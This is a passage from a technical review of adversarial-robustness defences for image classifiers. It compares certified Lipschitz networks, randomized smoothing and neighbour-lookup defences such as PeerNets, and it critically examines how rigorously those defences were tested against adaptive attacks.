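in the L2 norm, where p is a lower bound on the winning label's probability, above one half, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99.

The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. If all 64 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.898 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.32. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to 0.80, but the network has to run 10,000 times for one image. Using too few copies can make the output useless. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) studies the task of returning a set of labels that should include the right one even under attack, and reports that a smoothed network with 64 copies per image returned all ten CIFAR-10 labels for every test image.

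Randomized smoothing's certificate is also probabilistic, whereas a known Lipschitz constant gives a radius that holds with certainty. But randomized smoothing does not restrict the design of the network.

### Larger certified networks

Most earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks had at most 32 million parameters, and many could not even fit CIFAR-100 well. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters. They use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve vector lengths exactly, and update each matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix, which keeps it orthogonal. They approximate this step to save computation, so it adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The approximation introduces small errors, which they remove once per pass through the training data.

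Their network also has no convolutions. They prove that a convolution of a single feature channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture, so they shift some of the features by one position instead. An averaging kernel doesn't meet this condition because it shrinks differences between inputs. Neighbour averaging is meant to shrink those differences, while a certified network is designed to preserve them so that the scores stay far apart.

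On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an L2 radius of 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within that radius. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 0.7/255. The guarantees therefore cover much smaller perturbations than the usual 8/255.

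*Orthogonium* (2026) makes these networks easier to use by collecting orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers in one software library. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the approach to labelling every pixel in an image, with a setting in the loss that trades accuracy for robustness.

### Two stored points on a line

Suppose the stored examples have latent representations 0 and 1, and the lookup uses only the nearest one (K = 1). It replaces any x below 0.5 with 0 and any x above 0.5 with 1. A test input at 0 can move by almost 0.5 without changing the output. But inputs of 0.49 and 0.51 give outputs of 0 and 1, a change 50 times as large as the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit for closer pairs on either side of 0.5, so the lookup has no finite Lipschitz constant.

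The function f(x) = x is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it removes none of an attacker's perturbation. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 0.3, the output also moves from 0 to 0.3.

Whether this affects a label depends on the next layer, as with the six points in a plane. With a class boundary at 0.5, both functions give the same label for every input, and the jump is harmless because the label changes there anyway. With a boundary at 0.2, the lookup corrects the label of the input at 0.3 by moving it to 0.

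Even with the boundary at 0.5, the two functions let a defender prove different things. With f(x) = x, the output for 0.3 shows that the boundary is 0.2 away. The lookup returns 0 for both 0.3 and 0.49, so its output doesn't show how close 0.49 is to the boundary.

### When the jumps shrink

Softer weights remove the jump at 0.5. If each stored point xₖ has a weight proportional to exp(−(x − xₖ)²/b), a larger b spreads the weight more evenly. The output is then 1/(1 + exp((1 − 2x)/b)), which is steepest at 0.5, where its slope is 1/(2b).

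The next table compares the results for a perturbation from 0 to 0.3. The third column is the change in the output divided by the distance between the outputs for 0 and 1. The last column is the radius one can certify at x = 0 from the steepest slope alone. The true distance to the boundary is 0.5 in every row.

| Function | Output at 0 and 0.3 | Change as a share of the class distance | Steepest slope | Certified radius |
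|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, K = 1 | 0 and 0 | 0% | Unlimited | None |
| Soft weights, b = 0.1 | 0.00 and 0.02 | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Soft weights, b = 0.5 | 0.12 and 0.31 | 25% | 1 | 0.38 |
| Soft weights, b = 1 | 0.27 and 0.40 | 29% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| f(x) = x | 0 and 0.3 | 30% | 1 | 0.50 |

As the weights become softer, the certificate improves but the denoising disappears. With b = 1, the lookup passes on almost the same share of the perturbation as f(x) = x. Some conflict is unavoidable because a function that goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 has an average slope of 1, so if it is flat near both ends, it must be steeper than 1 somewhere in between. Denoising near the examples therefore makes the function steeper elsewhere, unless it also brings the classes closer together.

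Even with soft weights, the average can jump, because the lookup keeps only the K nearest of many stored examples. Where two examples tie for the last place, a tiny change in the input replaces one with the other. If K is 10 and the weights are equal, the average then jumps by a tenth of the distance between those two examples. The jump is small if the two are similar, or if the weights fall to almost zero by the tenth neighbour.

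Averaging over several random stored sets reduces jumps in the output only when the sets put the boundary in different places. Suppose each set has one example of class 0 at a random position between −0.2 and 0.2 and one of class 1 between 0.8 and 1.2, and the lookup returns the nearest example's label. Each set then has a single jump, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging the labels over ten fixed sets gives ten jumps of 0.1 each. With unlimited sets, the output becomes continuous, with a steepest slope of 5. Inputs below 0.3 still get exactly 0, so averaging keeps the full denoising near the examples.

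Randomized smoothing can also certify a lookup despite its jumps. With σ = 0.25, noisy copies of the input 0 fall below 0.5 with probability Φ(2) = 0.977, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. For the input 0.3, the probability is Φ(0.8) = 0.788 and the radius is 0.2. Computed from the true probabilities, these radii equal the exact distances to the boundary. However, the method needs many runs. At the speed Svoboda and colleagues measured for a PeerNet, classifying 10,000 noisy copies would take 150 seconds per image.

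### How earlier layers can mislead the search

In the one-dimensional example, the attacker moves the latent representation directly. A real attacker has to work through the layers before the lookup.

A small perturbation can change an input's nearest neighbours if these layers stretch some directions more than others. Enlarging every distance by the same factor would leave the neighbours unchanged. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, with stored examples at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the earlier layers compute u + 10v from an input (u, v). The stored examples are then at 0 and 1 in latent space. A perturbation of 0.06 that moves an input from (0, 0) to (0, 0.06) moves its latent representation from 0 to 0.6, so the search returns the wrong example. If the search used distances in the input space, the attacker would need a perturbation of at least 0.5 to change the result.

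A Lipschitz limit on the earlier layers prevents this. Let L be their constant, d₁ the latent distance from the clean input to the nearest stored example of its own class, and d₂ the distance to the nearest one of any other class. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ raises d₁ by at most L‖δ‖ and lowers d₂ by at most the same amount. The nearest example therefore keeps the right class as long as

‖δ‖ < (d₂ − d₁) / (2L).

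With d₁ = 1, d₂ = 5 and L = 4, the label of the nearest example is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.5. Raising L to 40 shrinks that radius to 0.05. A lookup can therefore be certified even though its output jumps, if the layers before it are smooth. For an average over K neighbours, the same argument has to cover all K.

The thesis also shows that if each layer in a chain multiplies changes by at most its own α, the whole network multiplies them by at most the product of the αs. For this to hold for input changes of up to r, each layer's limit must hold for changes of up to r times the product of all earlier limits. If the layers before a lookup can enlarge changes 20-fold, the lookup's limit must hold for latent changes of up to 10 to protect against input changes of up to 0.5. Svoboda and colleagues set no Lipschitz limit on the layers before the first lookup in their PeerNets.

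Results for the WNLL, the final layer that interpolates labels, fit this account. It helped against attacks with many small steps only after adversarial training, which makes the earlier layers less sensitive. However, those attacks relied on a substitute gradient. Rosar Kos Lassance combined his regularizer with Parseval training and with adversarial training, but not with a lookup.

### Cost, guarantees and unfamiliar inputs

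| | Lookup in stored examples | Parseval training or Laplacian regularizer | Certified Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work per prediction | A search, and several runs in PeerNets | One run | One run | Up to thousands of runs |
| Guaranteed radius | None, unless the earlier layers have a known limit | None | Certain | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Stored examples at prediction time | Required | None | None | None |
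| Main restriction | The store must cover the classes | Only encourages smoothness | Every layer must have a known limit | The network must tolerate noise |

One advantage of a lookup is that a defender can add or remove stored examples without retraining, while a smooth network has to update its weights to learn from new data. But the defender also has to protect the stored examples.

The methods also behave differently far from the training data. In the example with two stored points, the lookup turns an input of 100 into 1, so later layers receive an ordinary training representation with no sign that the input was unusual. The function f(x) = x passes on 100, which a later layer could in principle detect as unusual. But the signed distance to the boundary at 0.5 is 99.5, and a Lipschitz certificate guarantees the label within that radius. Randomized smoothing would also return a unanimous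 vote. An input can therefore have a large certified radius just because it is far from the boundary, even if it resembles nothing in the training set. Rejecting such inputs requires a separate check, such as the distance to the nearest stored example.

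## Whether the robustness holds against an attacker who knows the defence

Universal perturbations are a milder test of PeerNets than attacks computed for each image or attacks designed around the lookup. Svoboda and colleagues computed attacks for each CIFAR-10 image in both the 2018 preprint of their paper and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2019, but the two versions report different tests and different results.

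### The 2018 preprint

The preprint uses two attacks from Foolbox, an open-source attack library. Each tries ten perturbation sizes in ascending order and stops at the first that works. One, called gradient descent, adds a multiple of the gradient to the image. The other, FGSM, adds a multiple of the gradient's sign, so every colour value changes by the same amount. In the table, ε is the largest perturbation size allowed, and the L2 lengths are averages on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

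| Attack | ε | ResNet-32 fooled, % | PeerNet fooled, % | L2 length, ResNet-32 | L2 length, PeerNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, any wrong label | 0.1 | 59 | 22 | 28.55 | 102.11 |
| Gradient descent, towards "cat" | 0.1 | 16 | 3 | 125.59 | 176.83 |
| FGSM, towards "cat" | 0.1 | 23 | 8 | 234.41 | 416.36 |
| FGSM, any wrong label | 0.01 | 71.10 | 17.70 | 37.82 | 32.64 |
| FGSM, any wrong label | 0.1 | 89.70 | 61.60 | 109.41 | 324.76 |
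| FGSM, any wrong label | 1.0 | 98.90 | 91.21 | 218.99 | 608.98 |

Gradient descent fooled the ordinary network, ResNet-32, 59% of the time, which Svoboda and colleagues describe as almost three times the PeerNet's 22%. But gradient descent is a weak attack even on the ordinary network. With ε = 0.1, it fooled ResNet-32 less often than FGSM did with ε = 0.01. Under FGSM, the ordinary network's fooling rate is four times the PeerNet's at ε = 0.01, but only 1.5 times at 0.1 and 1.1 times at 1.0. The preprint has no result for the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), which lies between 0.01 and 0.1.

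The attack succeeded on 22 of only 100 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%, although the gap to ResNet-32 is too wide to be due to chance. According to the preprint, the one-step attacks were tested on the same 100 images, but 71.10% of 100 is not a whole number, so those rates must come from a larger sample of unstated size.

### The conference version

For ICLR, Svoboda and colleagues added PGD. The largest change is again on a scale from 0 to 255, averaged over images.

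| Attack | ResNet-32 fooled, % | PeerNet fooled, % | L2 length, ResNet-32 | L2 length, PeerNet | Largest change, ResNet-32 | Largest change, PeerNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 74.90 | 29.80 | 118.39 | 238.72 | 15.69 | 39.39 |
| FGSM | 98.97 | 93.04 | 213.22 | 627.41 | 3.93 | 11.90 |
| PGD | 100 | 100 | 30.06 | 400.32 | 0.62 | 16.25 |

PGD fooled both networks on every image, but it needed a budget of about 0.013 for ResNet-32 and 0.651 for the PeerNet. The PeerNet's budget is 50 times as large, though each budget depends on the single hardest image. Averaged over images, the largest change to any pixel is 26 times as large for the PeerNet, and the L2 length of the perturbation is 13 times as large. The PeerNet's average largest change, 16.25/255, is about twice the usual budget. This would be a very good result for a network without adversarial training if PGD had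 found the smallest perturbations that exist.

In an appendix, Svoboda and colleagues compare the PeerNet with two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-32, using the attack settings from a public code repository. The better of the two had 78.86% accuracy on clean images and 45.47% under attack, while the PeerNet had 77.44% and 64.76%. The PeerNet's clean accuracy in this comparison is about 12 points below the 89.30% reported in the universal-perturbation tests, and they do not explain the difference.

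A second appendix gives fooling rates, in percent, on 100 images. The white-box attack uses the network's gradient with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the right label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels. The black-box attack estimates the gradient by finite differences, changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes.

| Network | Attack | Budget | White-box | Black-box |
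|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | One step | 8/255 | 82 | 82 |
| PeerNet | One step | 8/255 | 34 | 14 |
| ResNet-32 | Iterative | 0.5/255 | 41 | 41 |
| ResNet-32 | Iterative | 8/255 | 100 | 100 |
| PeerNet | Iterative | 8/255 | 45 | 28 |
| PeerNet | Iterative | 12/255 | 63 | 37 |

These results fit poorly with the 64.76%. Suppose an attack changes 45% of the PeerNet's labels and never corrects a wrong one. If the PeerNet starts at 89% accuracy, its accuracy falls to between about 44% and 55%. If it starts at 77%, its accuracy falls to between about 32% and 55%. The first appendix does not give a budget, so its attack may have been allowed smaller changes, and testing on 100 images leaves an uncertainty of about ten points either way. But if both attacks allowed changes of up to 8/255, the PeerNet's 19-point lead over adversarial training depends largely on the choice of attack.

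### Signs of masked gradients

A defence can seem strong because its gradients send the attack in a useless direction, which is called gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they studied relied on it. They also listed five signs that often accompany it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues restate these signs in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). Svoboda and colleagues argue in the ICLR version of their paper that PeerNets give reasonable gradients and do not behave like a network with masked ones.

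| Sign of masked gradients | Result for the PeerNet |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Absent at 8/255, where the rates are 34% and 45% |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Absent, but the only black-box attack estimates gradients |
| Unbounded attacks fail on some images | Absent for PGD, which fooled every image |
| Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations | No test reported |
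| A larger budget does not help | Absent, since 12/255 fools more images than 8/255 |

The first row is less clear in the larger PGD test. PGD takes many steps, so it should find smaller perturbations than FGSM, which takes one. For ResNet-32 the average largest change drops from 3.93 with FGSM to 0.62 with PGD, but for the PeerNet it rises from 11.90 to 16.25. PGD also fooled the 7% of images on which FGSM failed, and these would raise the average. If the averages cover only fooled images, and the other 93% needed as much change as before, the additional 7% must have needed about 74/255 on average. That is possible, but it would mean that the extra steps brought no reduction for the other 93%.

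For a smooth network that always gives the same output for a given input, finite differences recover almost the same gradient as the white-box method. The black-box and white-box rates agree exactly for ResNet-32 in all three tests, but the PeerNet's black-box rates are lower than its white-box rates. Svoboda and colleagues take this as evidence against masking, because a black-box attacker should not do better than a white-box one. But the gap also suggests that the PeerNet's output jumps or varies between runs, and either would make its gradients less useful to an attacker.

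Suppose a new draw of stored images typically moves a class score by 0.01, and the true slope with respect to one colour value is 0.1. The attacker raises and lowers that value by 0.01 and compares the scores. The real difference is 0.002, while the random difference is about 0.014. The attacker would have to average 50 repetitions to bring the random difference down to the size of the real one, and repeat this for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image. A more informative black-box test would use perturbations computed on another network, or an attack that needs only the predicted labels. Svoboda and colleagues report neither for the attacks on individual images.

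Even a clean pass on all five signs would not settle the matter. Popovic and colleagues tested a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside an adversarially trained network, and whose designers had shown that it displayed none of the five. They attacked it first with ordinary PGD and then with gradients averaged over the noise,

g = (1/T) Σ ∇ₓ ℓ(f(x, zₜ), y),

where ℓ is the loss for the right label y and each zₜ is a fresh draw of the noise. This technique is called expectation over transformation. With T = 25, the random part of the gradient is a fifth as large as with a single draw. The table gives accuracy in percent under ten steps of PGD, for the version whose weights share one noise level per layer.

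| Network | Budget | Without noise | With noise, ordinary gradients | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2/255 | 42.33 | 44.84 | 40.60 |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 4/255 | 27.24 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

The noise appears to add as much as 10 points of accuracy under attack. But once the attacker averages over the noise, the noisy networks are less accurate than the same networks without it. This loss is clearest with iterative attacks. Under one-step attacks, some of the gain remained after averaging, including about a point on DeiT-S, a transformer.

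### Random stored sets and the choice of neighbours

PeerNets also draw their stored images at random. Svoboda and colleagues mention both a fixed set and repeated runs with different sets, but don't state which the attacks used. If the attack and the final prediction used the same fixed set, the attacker faced no randomness, but the result holds only for that set. If the network drew new images after the attack, the attacker had fitted the perturbation to neighbours that were no longer available.

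The attack software does not resolve this. Foolbox warns users that a model must always return the same output for the same input. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documents a later version than Svoboda and colleagues used, and none of the attacks it describes has an option for averaging over a model's randomness. A user can build the averaging into the model instead, but the ICLR version does not mention doing so.

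Randomness may be the smaller problem. Averaging over ten draws instead of one raised the PeerNet's clean accuracy by only about a point. If the predictions depend so little on which images are stored, a perturbation fitted to one set will probably often work on another.

The choice of neighbours is harder to attack. Backpropagation gives the gradient through the weights and features of the ten selected neighbours, but not which small change to the input would bring in different ones. In the earlier example with stored points at 0 and 1, a lookup of the single nearest point returns 0 for every input below 0.5. The gradient at 0.3 is therefore zero and gradient descent doesn't move, even though increasing the input by just over 0.2 would change the output to 1.

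An attacker who knows the stored examples can use a different loss. Let z be the latent representation of the input, a a stored example of the right class and b one of a wrong class. The attacker minimises

‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²,

whose gradient with respect to z is 2(a − b). This does not depend on z, so it is never zero unless a and b coincide, and each step against it moves z towards b. The layers before the lookup are differentiable, which lets the attacker pass this gradient back to the pixels. For a PeerNet, the attacker would use cosine distance and sum such terms over the pixel positions, choosing targets among the stored pixels that the later layers associate with the wrong class.

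The attacks in both versions of the paper had white-box access to the PeerNet. They use the network's output, through the usual training loss, the log-probability of a label, or Carlini and Wagner's loss, but neither version describes a loss aimed at the neighbour search. The formula for PGD uses ε both as the budget and as the length of each step. Followed literally, the formula leaves every colour value at its original level or at one end of the permitted range, apart from clipping at black and white. Foolbox's default is 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps.

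### Turning every image grey

One check on such results needs no access to the network. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that when pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, because every value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. On a test set with ten equally common classes, no classifier can label more than 10% of these squares correctly. The defence Carlini examined was reported to have more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at this budget, which is impossible.

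The check applies to PeerNets only if their ε is a fraction of the pixel range. Foolbox scales gradients by that range so that ε can be given as a fraction of it. The published norms are consistent with this. For ResNet-32, the largest change to a colour value was 0.62 on average, but an ε of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 255 would have limited every change to 0.013.

PeerNets reports fooling rates, the share of images whose predicted label the attack changes, so the limit has to be converted to a fooling rate. A network that labels the grey square "frog" is fooled on every image it did not already label "frog". If its clean predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, the fooling rate is 90%. With 89.3% clean accuracy, it could label at most 20.7% of the images "frog", which would be the 10% that are frogs plus the 10.7% it gets wrong, so the grey square fools it on at least 79.3%. Drawing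 new stored images for each prediction may change the label of the grey square, but it cannot restore any information about the original picture.

The published curve for gradient descent runs up to ε = 1.0, yet that attack fooled only 29.80% of images overall. The text defines ε as a limit on the largest change. Under that definition, the curve is far below the fooling rate of a grey square, and ResNet-32's 74.90% is also too low, since the same calculation gives at least 82.7%. Foolbox's documentation, however, describes ε in this attack as a step size along the gradient, which need not equal the largest change. In that case, the grey-square limit does not apply at the plotted values.

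At ε = 1.0, an attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, so an ideal attack would succeed every time. In the preprint, FGSM succeeded on 91.21% of images against the PeerNet at this setting. It therefore failed on 8.8% of them, compared with 1.1% against ResNet-32.

PGD's results are consistent with the limit. Its curve stops at around 0.4, and it needed up to 0.651 to fool the last image. The grey square can leave up to a fifth of the labels unchanged, so a few images could need more than 0.5.

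The one-step attacks thus missed perturbations that certainly exist, and their curves understate what an attacker can do at large budgets. This does not show that the PeerNet is weak at 8/255, because the limit has no bearing on changes that small. The ordinary network has the same shortfall, so it is not specific to the lookup. But the check weakens one argument against masking. Svoboda and colleagues count it in the PeerNet's favour that an unbounded attack always succeeds, and that PGD did so by following gradients. At a budget of 0.651, an attacker can erase the picture without using any gradient, so success there is poor evidence that the gradients are useful at smaller budgets.

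### What an adaptive evaluation requires

In an adaptive attack, the evaluator works out which part of the defence would stop a standard attack and changes the attack accordingly, which takes more than knowing the model's weights. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so an evaluator cannot just run a fixed list of attacks.

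The defence that Carlini examined shows how much a robustness result can depend on one detail. When part of a defence has no useful gradient, an attacker can run that part normally on the forward pass and use the gradient of a simple substitute on the backward pass. The designers' evaluation used a substitute for a step where the true gradient worked better. Carlini removed the substitute by changing one line of code, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then released code with an additional rounding step, but their evaluation lacked a substitute where it needed one. Adding it broke the defence again. They sent a third version, which Carlini broke by disabling one line.

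To attack a lookup, the attacker should keep the true gradient of the attention weights but use a substitute gradient or a distance-based loss for the selection of neighbours. For a PeerNet with random stored sets, the attacker should also average over many draws, and the final test should use new draws. Each image needs enough steps and several random starting points, because one run may miss a perturbation that another finds. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the accuracy noticeably, the attack has not converged.

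Comparing accuracy under attack with accuracy on clean images can expose a faulty test. An attacker who may leave the image unchanged can do at least as well as no attack, so accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy. The defence in Carlini's example had reported accuracies of 83% on clean images and 94% under attack. Its designers explained that it removed noise from the inputs, but even then, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than theirs.

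### Later attacks on neighbour-based defences

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which collects the labels of an input's neighbours at every layer, has been tested against an attacker who knows the defence. Papernot and McDaniel reported that an attacker who targets it often has to change what the picture shows. *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin, 2019) later compared three attacks on a version with 98.83% clean accuracy.

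| Attack | Accuracy left, % | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel's attack | 16.02 | 3.459 |
| Mean attack | 13.13 | 4.408 |
| Sitawarin's gradient attack | 0.00 | 2.164 |

The gradient attack fooled the classifier on every image, with changes 37% smaller on average than those of Papernot and McDaniel's attack. Their claim about visible changes held only for some images, where the perturbation altered the meaning of the picture. Other perturbations were imperceptible. Sitawarin sees some hope for the defence in these results, and a sign that L2 length does not always reflect how visible a change is.

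*knn defense* is another method that searches for neighbours among a network's intermediate activations. Its developers first reported that it surpassed the best existing defences, but they then built a stronger attack that found smaller perturbations than their first one had. On their code page, they now describe the published results as inaccurate and say the method is not a significant improvement over adversarial training, except possibly in accuracy on clean images.

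That stronger attack comes from *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020). The paper re-evaluates a variant of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors that searches only the layer before the classifier, and a version of Dubey and colleagues' web-scale defence that takes its neighbours from the training set and weights them equally. It therefore does not test the web-scale defence with a store of a billion images or with the rule that favours confident neighbours.

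These methods all predict from neighbours' labels or scores, whereas a PeerNet averages neighbours' features and computes further layers from the result, so an attack on one does not carry over directly to the other. But in both, the perturbed input determines its own neighbours, and the attacks exploit this. PeerNets have one advantage over Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which is that their earlier layers were trained with the neighbour lookup in place. Nobody has measured how much harder this makes it for an attacker to control which neighbours are retrieved.

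### Other defences that act at prediction time

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including mixup inference, which blends the input with random training images. Pang and colleagues had already attacked mixup inference using gradients averaged over many random blends, so averaging gradients is not enough for a complete evaluation.

Croce and colleagues reached a similar result in 2022 for defences that optimise either the input or the network at prediction time. None of the defences they tested clearly improved on the underlying fixed network, and some made it less robust and needed more computation. A plain lookup of similar training examples involves no such optimisation, but it relies on the same assumption that extra computation on an input can undo a perturbation chosen with that computation in mind.

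Purification by diffusion models is closer to neighbour averaging in its aim. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the test image to mask the perturbation, runs the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. It uses the model's weights instead of stored examples, so it has no search whose jumps would block the gradient. However, the noise is random, and the attacker has to pass the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Evaluators who save memory by approximating that gradient may overestimate the defence's robustness. In 2023, Lee and Kim found that PGD with the full gradient, averaged over the noise, left such defences less accurate than in earlier evaluations.

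A more recent defence combines randomness with an ensemble, which merges several predictions into one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that both caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques and a budget of 8/255, they lowered the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

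Evaluators can also make mistakes. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the defence's limit, so it overstated how well the attack worked. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and added those of a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. An independent test of PeerNets would need as much scrutiny as the original test.

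### The missing test of PeerNets

Nobody appears to have published an independent adaptive attack on PeerNets. The paper's ICLR listing has the abstract but no referee reports, so it does not show whether referees questioned the attacks. The Ecosyste.ms entry for the independent implementation of PeerNets includes no robustness results.

PeerNets are also hard to rank against other defences. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking for image classifiers, is designed for networks that give the same output every time and have usable gradients. A PeerNet that draws its stored images at random gives varying outputs, and its neighbour search means its gradients may not be usable. By 2024, the best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list kept more than 70% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The PeerNet's white-box result at that size implies at most about 55%, from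 a weaker attack on 100 images. The comparison is uneven because the leading networks are far larger than ResNet-32 and were trained with artificially generated images.

Computing time is not a serious obstacle to testing a PeerNet properly. In 2018, Svoboda and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds for one run on 100 images, using code they had not optimised. At that speed, an attack with 100 steps and 25 draws of stored images per step needs 2,500 runs, or about an hour for 100 images. For 1,000 images it would take roughly ten hours, or perhaps thirty with the gradient computation included.
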